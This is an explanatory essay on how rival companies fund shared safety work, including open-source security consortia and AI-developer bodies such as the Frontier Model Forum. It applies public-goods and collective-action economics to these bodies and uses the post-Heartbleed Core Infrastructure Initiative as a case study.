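# Industry consortium funding of shared safety infrastructure, and how it fails

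## What is an industry safety consortium, and what is it meant to fix?

An industry safety consortium is a group of companies, many of them competitors, that pool money or staff for safety work they all depend on. The consortium may support code, tests, audits, staff or research. Work that reduces risk for a whole industry and its public is part of that industry's shared safety infrastructure. Software companies have run such consortia for open-source security since 2014, and developers of the most capable AI models have had one since 2023.

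Banks, telephone networks and AI laboratories run many of the same free software libraries. A flaw in one library exposes all of them, and a repair protects all of them no matter who paid for it, so each would rather let another pay. AI developers have a similar incentive to let others pay for safety tests. If one develops and publishes a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its rivals can use the test too.

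In June 2026 nineteen organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase, launched Akrites, a consortium to repair flaws in open-source software. They wrote in an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that "no vendor's walls are high enough to make this someone else's problem". They also conceded that some companies had already contributed a great deal and that "collectively, we need to contribute more".

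### How open-source software is made and repaired

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change it without paying. Many well-known projects, including Linux, the Apache web server and Python, came out of universities and publicly funded research rather than companies, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Signs Open Letter*.

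An open source project has one or more maintainers, often unpaid, who keep it working and decide what goes into it. Users who find bugs send them reports or proposed changes. The maintainers review and test these, then publish new versions that include the changes they accept. Companies build those versions into their own products, often without having chosen the project, because a library they did choose depends on it, directly or through other libraries. Programmers call the original project "upstream" and the products that contain it "downstream". Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft executive, wrote in 2020 that open source has "no central authority responsible for quality and maintenance" (TechRadar, *Open source software should soon be more secure than ever*).

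Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it to the maintainer in confidence, and the two agree on an embargo, meaning they keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix. The maintainer then publishes the fix, and every downstream user has to install it quickly, because attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it closes. For this reason, Akrites' founders promised to judge themselves by how many systems install a fix rather than by how many fixes they release.

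When a Google engineer fixes a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, competitors such as Microsoft and Amazon get the same fix. Any number of firms can copy the code without using it up, but its maintainers have limited time. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OpenSSL's security inbox had grown from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, as AI models made flaws easier to find. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people running the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

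Companies may spend too little on the software they share, and they may also get in each other's way when they do spend. Each firm that scans a library for its own protection adds to the reports one maintainer has to handle, and a consortium that merges the duplicates can help even if it brings no new money. The capacity to fix flaws is scarcer than the capacity to find them. In the Linux Foundation's launch announcement (2026), Varun Badhwar, the chief executive of Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of recently validated open-source flaws had been patched. Endor Labs sells security tools and the announcement gives no source for the figure, but it fits what the maintainers describe.

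### What rival AI developers share

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' consortium, uses a more exact definition to decide who may join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on standard benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore qualify by beating the models of a year ago, even if newer ones are better. The Forum deliberately chose this looser bar to admit more than the two or three leading companies.

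Developers keep most of these models private, so there is no common library whose repair would protect them all. But the developers face common dangers and need methods to detect and control them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, but all six companies now need a sound way to audit a model at about the same time, and a method that one paid to develop could serve the other five.

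AI companies share the benefits of safety work less reliably than users of open-source software share the benefits of a fix, which matters when applying lessons from one field to the other. A patch to OpenSSL works for everyone who installs it, but a method for testing an AI model usually needs adapting to each company's system, and a research grant may produce no usable method at all. Checking whether a patch fixes a known security flaw is also much easier than checking whether a study has made AI models safer.

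### Public goods, club goods and pooled money

Economists call something a public good if anyone can use it without paying and one user's use does not diminish it. A bug fix in free software is a standard example. Akrites' participants promise to return their fixes to each project, where companies that never joined can download them. A club good is a shared benefit that its providers can withhold from those who do not pay. Early warning of a flaw is one example. During an embargo, firms that have been told about the flaw can prepare their defences, while other firms do not know they need to. The embargo limits the risk of a leak, which grows with each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw, but it also gives companies a reason to want to be included.

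Free-riding means benefiting from shared work while contributing nothing, or less than the benefit would justify. In 2026 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, endorsed an open letter accusing universities of roughly this, on the grounds that they have come to depend more on open technologies while investing less in them. But universities produced much of the software in the first place, and how far any user is free-riding depends on what counts as a contribution.

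A pooled fund is money from several sponsors that one body spends under common rules. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and has received contributions from four AI companies and four philanthropic donors. A directed fund is a pot of money with its own members, purpose and governing board inside the Linux Foundation, the largest body in this field. The Linux Foundation describes Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for open-source security, as a directed fund.

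Agenda capture occurs when a fund's choices about what to support shift away from its stated purpose and toward its sponsors' interests. Suppose a fund exists to protect the most critical open-source software, and cloud companies hold most of its board seats. They vote to fund scanning tools that their customers want and pass over a small data-compression library that hospitals rely on but no cloud company sells. This would be agenda capture even if every grant were useful.

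### The consortia and their funds

The Linux Foundation began as a home for Linux and now hosts many projects. Its website describes it as a neutral hub where organisations build open technology together. It set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. In the Linux Foundation's account from that spring, members and advisers identify the projects to support. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) absorbed the initiative in 2020 and added membership fees to a model that had relied on grants. It was still announcing new members in November 2026 (OpenSSF, 2026). A 2026 Linux Foundation announcement of new grants lists the sponsors of Alpha-Omega, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists those of the AI Safety Fund.

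| Body | Began | Parent | Who pays | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | 2007 | None | Corporate members; income from events and training | Host and manage open technology projects | Linux Foundation |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | 2014 | Linux Foundation | Amazon, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others | Fund developers of critical, under-resourced projects | Linux Foundation |
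| OpenSSF | 2020 | Linux Foundation | Members, at first including GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan, Microsoft and Red Hat | Combine scattered efforts on open-source security | TechRadar |
| Alpha-Omega | 2022 | Linux Foundation | Anthropic, AWS, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Make security grants to projects and package registries | Linux Foundation |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | None | Member companies' fees | Develop and share safety practices for frontier AI | Frontier Model Forum |
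| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; four philanthropic donors | Fund independent AI safety and security research | Frontier Model Forum |
| Akrites | 2026 | Linux Foundation | Founding members, in money and staff; seed money from Alpha-Omega | Coordinate the repair and disclosure of flaws | Linux Foundation |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. All four also sponsor Alpha-Omega and joined Akrites at its launch. This overlap is one reason to look to open-source security for hints about how AI developers will behave as sponsors, though they are paying for different work in each case.

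Akrites is the hardest to judge because it is so new. In *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that it would start accepting flaw reports the following month. Poireault also counted at least five such initiatives announced within two months, including Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. The two firms are also founding members of Akrites, so they are backing a public good as well as a service for Red Hat's customers.

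### Trade associations and charities

All of these bodies are non-profits or parts of one, and American tax law distinguishes between non-profits that are charities and those that are trade associations. A charity, classed as 501(c)(3), must serve the public. Its permitted purposes include scientific work and testing for public safety, and donors can generally deduct their gifts from taxable income (ProPublica's database entry for a local charity, *Belmont Citizens Forum Inc*). A trade association, classed as 501(c)(6), serves its members' common business interest. The IRS, the US tax authority, allows it to lobby on matters relevant to its purpose, and the IRS's *Exemption requirements* require it to draw meaningful support from its members.

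The Linux Foundation is a trade association. Its 2024 tax return, which appears in Siviq's *The Linux Foundation*, lists it as a 501(c)(6) organization, and ProPublica's *The Linux Foundation* classes it as a business league, the legal category for trade associations. Gifts to business leagues are not tax deductible. The foundation's revenue grew from $31 million in 2014 to $221 million in 2024. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, OpenSSF, Alpha-Omega and Akrites all took shape inside it as initiatives or funds rather than as separate charities.

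The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the same class. Each voting member appoints one director. In its return for July 2023 to June 2024, of which Siviq holds a copy, the Forum reported $2.0 million in membership dues and no grants paid, because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, then administered the AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum, a trade association, has since managed the fund directly, including the part of its money that came from philanthropists.

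A trade association can still pay for public goods. Its members may well have a common interest in safer software, and the Linux Foundation's projects give away fixes that anyone can use. The Forum describes its work as a public benefit and does not lobby, although it legally could. But the legal class matters when the members' interests diverge from the public's. While a charity's directors have to justify a grant by its value to the public, a trade association's directors answer to its members. Its tax class does not oblige them to fund work that the public needs and the members would rather avoid.

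### Three tests of a pooled fund

Nearly everyone with a computer benefits from safer open-source code, so a fund that had to collect from every beneficiary would always fail. A fairer test of whether beneficiaries pay is to take the large companies that depend heavily on the work and could easily afford a share, and compare what they pay with what they gain.

Board seats show which sponsors could influence a fund's agenda, but they don't prove that those sponsors have captured it. Sponsors often know where the dangers lie and may vote for the work the public needs. Comparing a fund's choices with its stated purpose gives better evidence, but the comparison should include the proposals it turned down, which funds seldom publish.

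Does the money reach work that would otherwise go undone? This question covers both neglected work, which has high public value but which no firm, government or charity would otherwise fund adequately, and additionality, the part of a fund's spending that would not have happened without it. If a fund spends $10 million and its sponsors cut $4 million from their own budgets for the same work, only $6 million is additional. Nobody can observe what the sponsors would have done without the fund, so estimates must rely on indirect signs, such as the sponsors' earlier spending or whether a project had any other source of money.

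A fund can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A single company could pay for everything while its rivals free-ride, yet all the money could still go to a neglected library. A fund with a hundred satisfied members could spend their dues on tools that the largest members were about to build anyway.

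## Why would competing firms pay for safety work that everyone can use?

Economic theory predicts that companies that depend on the same library will pay for some of the work of securing it, but not enough, and that the largest companies will cover most of the cost. It also predicts a limit on what a consortium will do for the public, even if its members cooperate perfectly.

### The right amount of a public good

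The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". He called public goods "collective consumption goods", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

Someone buying a laptop compares its price with what it is worth to them. A security fix serves every user at once, so a group deciding whether to buy it should compare its cost with its total worth to all of them. The group should keep buying fixes until the next one costs as much as it is worth to everyone together. James Buchanan's 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* states this condition using each person's marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of other goods they would give up for one more unit. At the efficient amount, these rates add up to the marginal cost.

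Samuelson argued that no market would find the right amount of a public good, because people can enjoy the good whether or not they admit to wanting it. Economic Sociology's *Paul Samuelson* (2017) quotes his remark that each person gains by pretending "to have less interest" in the good "than he really has". If a consortium bills companies according to how much they say they value safer code, they have a reason to understate it.

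### Five firms and one fund

Suppose five firms, A to E, depend on the same software and together spend G million dollars on securing it. A firm that pays g million of that total has a net gain, in millions of dollars, of v × ln(G) − g, where v measures how heavily it depends on the software. The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, much as the first few audits of a neglected library find more than later ones. The value of v is 8 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C, and 1 for both D and E.

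One more dollar of spending returns v/G dollars to a firm, so a firm will pay only while the total, G, is below its own v. Firms D and E would therefore stop paying when the total reaches $1 million, C at $2 million, B at $4 million and A at $8 million. At $8 million, another dollar would return 50 cents to B, 25 cents to C and 12.5 cents each to D and E, so none of them pays. A has no reason to cut back, because below $8 million each dollar it spends returns more than a dollar. Voluntary spending therefore totals $8 million, all from A.

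The five net gains add up to 16 × ln(G) − G. Each additional dollar brings the group 16/G dollars, which falls to 1 when G is 16, so the group's total net gain is highest at that point. The firms would be better off as a group if they spent twice as much.

| Firm | v | Pays voluntarily | Net gain | Pays in proportion to v | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8.6 | 8 | 14.2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 8.3 | 4 | 7.1 |
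| C | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 25.3 | 16 | 28.4 |

Raising the total from $8 million to $16 million makes the group $3.1 million better off. But if the firms split the bill in proportion to their benefits, which looks fair, A gets all the improvement and the other four do worse than when A paid for everything. Doubling the total is worth 0.69 × v to each firm, so B, C, D and E together would pay at most $5.5 million for it. A has to pay at least $10.5 million of the $16 million, or about 65% of the cost for 50% of the benefit, and it still comes out ahead. A lopsided list of sponsors is therefore weak evidence that a fund has failed, because it may reflect the only split that every member would accept.

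This result depends partly on the logarithm, which makes zero spending infinitely bad, so at least one firm always pays. If the first million achieved little because a fund had to hire staff and write rules before it could fix anything, the same firms might spend nothing.

### Why large members pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson worked out when a group will provide itself with a shared benefit. One member will buy it alone if that member's own gain is larger than the total cost. If a security tool costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to an industry, any firm that receives more than a fifth of the benefit should buy it without waiting for the others. Large members therefore tend to pay a disproportionate share, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he intended no moral judgement.

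An industry with a few dominant firms may therefore do better than one with many equal firms. If sixteen firms, each with v = 1, replaced the five above, the best total for the group would still be 16, but the voluntary total would fall from 8 to 1.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the shared good even if it paid the full cost. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice who isn't paying, and they may or may not reach an agreement. In a "latent" group, nobody notices if one member doesn't pay, and Olson expected such groups to provide nothing unless members were compelled or separately rewarded. The handful of companies that build frontier AI models look like a privileged or intermediate group. The millions of businesses that use open-source software are a latent group, though a few of them are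 large enough to fund shared work alone.

Olson thought the large firm could seldom get the others to contribute by threatening to stop paying, since the firm that benefits most also loses most when the spending stops. The group reaches its best total only if members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefits. Firm B would then pay a quarter of every dollar spent, and each of the five firms would want the group to spend exactly $16 million. But the firms would have to sign a contract to share costs this way, and four of them prefer to let A pay.

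### The public outside the industry

When attackers exploit a flaw in a hospital's software, much of the loss falls on patients. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of AI's potential harms also fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in reducing them.

Suppose people outside the industry value the work at v = 48. Adding the firms' 16 gives 64, so the best total for society is $64 million, where 64/G equals 1. Even if the firms cooperated perfectly, they would stop at $16 million, a quarter of that amount. The voluntary total of $8 million is an eighth. At $16 million, one more dollar of funding would be worth four dollars to society, but only one of those four would go to the firms.

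Pooling can stop firms from free-riding on each other, but it leaves a gap between the industry's interest and the public's, because a firm that counts all its partners' gains still has no reason to count anyone else's. Under this formula, firms that cooperate perfectly achieve a fraction of the social optimum equal to their share of the total value. Nobody has measured that share for open-source security or for AI, and the figure of 48 is only an illustration. The firms' share is probably smaller for AI catastrophes than for software flaws, since a software company loses customers and pays damages when its product fails, while the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed anything a company could pay.

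Government money could close part of the funding gap, although firms might then cut their own spending. A law that made companies pay for the harm they caused could also narrow the gap, because it would make safety work worth more to them. Both are outside a consortium's control.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The example assumes that a dollar does the same good whoever spends it. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that free-riding depends on how separate efforts combine, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied this idea to computer security. In Varian's model, each party chooses its effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The chance that the system works rises with the sum of the efforts in one case, the smallest effort in another, and the largest in the third. Varian compares these cases to a city wall whose strength depends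 on everyone's labour, a wall that fails at its lowest point, and a set of walls where only the highest matters.

The value of a code audit depends mostly on total effort, since each additional hour of review can find flaws, whoever pays for it. Varian finds that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then does all the work, as firm A did, and that this may be the wrong party. The company that cares most about a library may not be the one that can audit it most cheaply. A pooled fund has a clear advantage over separate spending in this case, because it can take money from the companies that care and give it to the best reviewers.

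The order of pledges also matters in this case. If A can make an irrevocable announcement first that it will pay nothing, B will pay $4 million. Total funding falls by half, but A's net gain rises from $8.6 million to $11.1 million. Varian advises making the parties with the lowest benefit-cost ratios commit first. For a fund, that would mean collecting the small sponsors' pledges before the largest sponsor makes its own.

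Industry-wide safeguards are closer to a weakest-link problem. If thieves can steal a dangerous model from one developer, strong security at the others does little good. No company gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so the company with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the level of care for all. Free-riding is a smaller problem than it is for audits, because a company that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection. When all the companies are identical, the best voluntary outcome is also the best possible one for them. But if they differ, reliability falls as more companies join the industry, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless.

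A fund for this kind of work should spend its money on the least secure developers, including those that never joined. Giving every developer the same free security software would help, but a prize for the most secure developer would not. Funding only helps companies that can't afford to improve their security. For companies that aren't interested in doing so, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and anyone who falls below it must pay for the others' losses. A voluntary consortium can write such a standard but can't impose it on outsiders.

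A shared AI test is closest to a "best shot" good, where the benefit to everyone depends on the best single effort. If five developers each build a mediocre test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the industry still has only a mediocre test. Hirshleifer found that in such cases it is efficient for only the lowest-cost developer to spend, and that the shortfall is worse than when efforts add up. In Varian's simpler model, the shortfall is the same in both cases. Either way, a fund should avoid dividing its money evenly among members' favourite projects. Since nobody knows in advance which team will produce the best test, it makes sense to pay for a few early attempts and then put most of the money behind the strongest.

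Most real work mixes these cases. Each audit of a library adds to the protection from earlier audits, but an attacker needs only one badly protected library to get into a product that contains hundreds. A fund that kept auditing the best-known projects would be strengthening the wrong libraries.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, in a way that patches do not. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the producer of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models. A question only separates good models from better ones while it is hard for them, so the producer has to keep replacing questions, at a rising cost. Models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release. In the paper's model, the producer captures only a fraction α of the benchmark's social value, so it stops investing when α times the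 value of further improvement equals the cost of that improvement. If α is one tenth, it stops while another dollar of spending would still be worth ten dollars to society.

Publishing the questions also spoils them, because they end up in training data. A shared test is therefore not quite a public good. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret, publishing the procedures, and funding the work with continuing public or quasi-public money. They use data from micro1, a platform for expert labour, to argue that few people can write hard questions. Their result on underinvestment depends only on α being less than one, not on those data.

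### When the sponsors are rival AI laboratories

Companies that share an encryption library usually compete over something else, but AI developers compete over the models that the safety work concerns, so a useful method may help a rival sell its product. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, suggests that a laboratory might withhold safety findings to keep a reputation as "the only safe lab", or because safer models are often more useful.

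In the five-firm example, suppose A loses 25 cents of business for every dollar its rivals gain from the shared work. The rivals' values add up to 8, so A's effective v drops from 8 to 6. This lowers the voluntary total to $6 million, even though the public's interest in the work has not changed.

Formal models from 2026 mostly study how fast laboratories develop AI. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. In the model, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan notes that even the common rule falls short of a social optimum because it ignores losses outside the laboratories.

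Gan holds safety effort fixed in the main model, so the laboratories never choose how much to contribute. But a side calculation suggests that more safety research would reduce risk much less than coordinating on a slower pace. Raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while coordinating on a slower pace cuts it to 4.1%. The 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the ranking of the two policies matters more than the figures. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that, in a model of two firms, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development possibly can.

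*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms can free-ride even without a shared fund, by delaying their own releases to learn from rivals' experiments. It also finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release too early.

Market pressure leads firms to pay for some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider's safety training helps all its customers, but the provider recovers only part of that value through fees, so it may invest too little. The agencies, which suffer directly when a chatbot gives bad advice, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. It suggests that pooled money adds least where customers punish failures quickly,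 and that a fund should look for harms that no paying customer will notice in time.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues without a formal model that preparing for AI emergencies is a public good, because society shares the benefits while the companies that slow down or keep staff in reserve bear the costs. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough to avert a climate disaster. Like AI developers, some players did not know where the danger threshold lay, and cooperation collapsed even among those who wanted to cooperate.

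Requiring firms to contribute would remove their choice to free-ride. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that too little exploratory AI safety research gets done because its benefits spill over to others. It argues that a law requiring AI companies to join a mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it insures, would in effect make them buy into a joint research venture. None of these models covers rival laboratories choosing how much to pay into a voluntary safety fund. The five-firm example is still the better guide to that decision, provided it also includes A's fear of helping its rivals.

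### What sponsors get for themselves

The example implies that only one firm would pay, yet four AI companies sponsor the AI Safety Fund and many more belong to OpenSSF. Olson noted one reason the burden might spread, which is that a firm that has already paid a lot feels poorer and less willing to pay more, while firms that got the benefit free feel richer. But a few million dollars hardly changes the wealth of Google or Microsoft. Some sponsors may also care about safety for its own sake. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the concern in OpenAI's charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", but also notes that the laboratories remain private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

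Olson's main answer was the selective incentive, a reward that goes only to those who pay or a penalty for those who don't. Suppose firm D is considering a $100,000 membership when the fund already has $8 million. It would gain about $12,500 from the additional shared work its fee would fund. It will therefore join only if membership brings it at least $87,500, or seven eighths of the fee, in benefits unrelated to the fund's purpose. Trade associations have long understood this, and Olson lists credit references, help with collecting bills, and technical advice among the services that kept their members paying.

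One reward for funding shared safety work is early information about flaws. James Buchanan's "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965) uses swimming pools to model goods of this kind, which fall between purely private and purely public goods. Each new member of a swimming club shares the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the best number of members is usually finite. Similarly, each new member who receives early warnings adds to the risk of a leak. This reward can invite capture, since members who already have the warning may prefer a small club and a long embargo while everyone else remains exposed.

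Reputation and hiring are milder incentives. A company that sponsors safety work can show customers that it takes safety seriously and meet maintainers and researchers it might later hire. Sponsors who want publicity will favour projects that make good announcements over the routine upkeep of old code, while those who want recruits will favour fields in which they are hiring. A fund can satisfy both groups by publishing their names and inviting them to its conferences, without letting them choose the grants.

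Avoiding regulation is a more dangerous motive for funding shared safety work. A well-publicised fund helps companies argue that they can manage their own risks, which gives them a reason to favour research that makes new rules look unnecessary over research that supports the case for them. Firms can also free-ride, because lighter rules benefit companies that never paid. The motive may therefore explain why the largest firms start a fund, but it gives a small firm little reason to join.

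Sponsors who pay for influence over the spending create the most direct risk of capture, because control is what they are buying. Olson gives the example of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, in the mid-twentieth century. About 5% of its members contributed roughly half its money, and fewer than 1% had held 63% of its directorships. This did not betray the lobby's purpose, which was to advance its members' interests, but the same pattern could betray the purpose of a safety fund. Free-riding that leaves one or two large companies with most of the bill also gives them the strongest claim to decide how the money is spent. If the fund refuses them, there may be nobody else willing to cover the cost.

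## What did the Core Infrastructure Initiative buy after Heartbleed?

Before 2014 almost no company paid for the routine upkeep of OpenSSL, although banks, phone makers and much of the web relied on it. Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, companies had begun to pool money in the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid developers, auditors and toolmakers until OpenSSF absorbed it in 2020. OpenSSL improved a great deal in those years, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the fund caused.

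### A missing length check

Computers that share an encrypted connection can exchange short "heartbeat" messages to check that the other end is still there. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other returns the same data. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the data it received. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent thousands, and get back that byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. Each request could expose up to 64 kilobytes, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), and the attacker could repeat the request. The memory might hold passwords or the private keys that prove a website's identity.

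The fix was little more than one comparison, which Ericson (2026) reproduces in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*. OpenSSL now adds the message's claimed length to the size of its fixed parts and discards the message if the total exceeds what arrived. Anyone could have read the faulty code during the two years before Google and the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were open to attack when the flaw became public on 7 April 2014.

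### What OpenSSL lived on

Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, described its finances that month in an essay, "Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride", which Zeus News reprinted. His OpenSSL Software Foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, estimated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. It would have paid for eight hours at the foundation's own consulting rate of $250 an hour.

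Donations were a small part of OpenSSL's income. The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, but its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. Customers paid for what they alone needed: new features, versions adapted to their own systems, or help with certification under FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic software. With very few exceptions, they did not pay for code review, simplification or security work, so they were free-riding on the upkeep that everyone shared. Marquess thought the FIPS work had arguably made the code worse, and it took developers away from improving the rest.

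The foundation held about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on because the few qualified developers had no time, so more customers would not have helped much in the short run. Only one of those developers, Stephen Henson, had no other job, and he lived on contract work. Marquess wanted at least six people working on OpenSSL full time without having to look for contracts. Walden reports that by April 2014 the project had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, lacked a policy for handling vulnerabilities, and still supported a version from 2005.

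In the week after the news broke, about 200 people sent donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling roughly $9,000. Marquess wanted the money to come from governments and the large companies that built OpenSSL into products they sold, rather than from individuals. Many of those companies, he wrote, had "never lifted a finger" to contribute.

### Pledges by telephone

Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, called some of those companies. Each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years, he told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). Seventeen days after the bug became public, the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the Initiative with twelve corporate backers. Digital Trends reported thirteen, including Qualcomm, and a total of about $3.9 million. That total equals thirteen such pledges over three years.

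Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined by the end of May. Zemlin then put the amount raised at $5.4 million, according to eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014). Eighteen three-year pledges add up to exactly that, so he was almost certainly counting pledges rather than money already received. The fund could expect about $1.8 million a year.

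OpenSSL was fifteen years old by then, and some of the companies that used it had hired its developers and knew how few there were. The project had brought in $2,000 a year despite years of need. After Heartbleed, a few telephone calls raised 900 times as much for OpenSSL and similar projects.

Google pledged no more than NetApp, a much smaller maker of data storage, whereas in the five-firm example the firm with the most at stake pays for everything. One likely reason is that $100,000 was a minor expense for every company on the list, and in April 2014 it bought good publicity as well as safer code. Equal shares are also easy to agree on by telephone, because no company has to say how much it depends on the software. But an equal share has to be small enough for the least interested company to accept, even if the largest would have paid several times more.

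### From salaries to tools

Five weeks after the launch, the Linux Foundation (2014) named the first three projects. OpenSSL would get two full-time developers, and a separate group, the Open Crypto Audit Project, would get money to audit OpenSSL's code. The other two projects were OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in securely to remote machines, and the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. Zemlin told eWeek that the Initiative did not disclose what it paid each project.

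The Initiative later published the amounts of some grants. In early 2015, Zemlin wrote in the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* that it had given $60,000 to Werner Koch, who maintained GnuPG almost alone. GnuPG encrypts email and lets users confirm that a software package is genuine. Koch had been close to running out of money. A month after the grant, news of his situation brought in more than $100,000 from other donors, including Facebook and the payments company Stripe.

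In June 2015 the Linux Foundation (2015) announced three grants for work that would help many projects at once. The largest went to Reproducible Builds. Users normally download a compiled program rather than its source code, so an attacker who controls the machine that compiles it can add malicious code without leaving a trace in the source. Reproducible Builds aimed to ensure that everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program, bit for bit, so that anyone can detect such tampering. The Fuzzing Project found bugs by feeding programs large amounts of random input. TIS Interpreter was meant to detect bugs without wasting maintainers' time on false alarms, and its developers were to try it first on OpenSSL.

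| Recipient | Work | Published sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Two full-time developers | None | Linux Foundation |
| Open Crypto Audit Project | Audit of OpenSSL | None | Linux Foundation |
| OpenSSH | Development | None | Linux Foundation |
| NTP | Development | None | Linux Foundation |
| GnuPG | Maintenance and development | $60,000 | Linux Foundation |
| Reproducible Builds | Ways to check a program against its source code | $200,000 | Linux Foundation |
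| Fuzzing Project | Automated bug-finding | $60,000 | Linux Foundation |
| TIS Interpreter | Bug-finding without false alarms | $192,000 | Linux Foundation |

The published sums add up to $512,000, less than a tenth of the $5.4 million. Salaries for OpenSSL's developers presumably made up much of the rest, but outsiders cannot work out how much the fund paid for a year of a maintainer's time or compare that with the cost of a tool.

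The Initiative did pay for maintenance, but three years after the launch its Nicko van Someren said that it "would rather pay for work that has long-term value" than preserve the status quo (interview in Linux Pro Magazine, *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*). There is a good case for this, since a fuzzing tool can serve hundreds of projects and a salary only one. But OpenSSL had become dangerous because its customers also preferred to pay for something new, and a fund with the same preference may leave the upkeep undone again.

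According to the same article, one reason to pool the money is that some open-source developers refuse to take it directly from a company but will accept it from the Linux Foundation, which they see as fairly neutral. The Initiative could therefore fund developers whom Google or Microsoft could not fund directly.

### The census and the badge

OpenSSL was an obvious choice for funding in April 2014, but finding less famous projects in the same condition required research. The Initiative and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for a census by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, began with the packages in every basic installation of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, then added others that they or other people already suspected of needing help.

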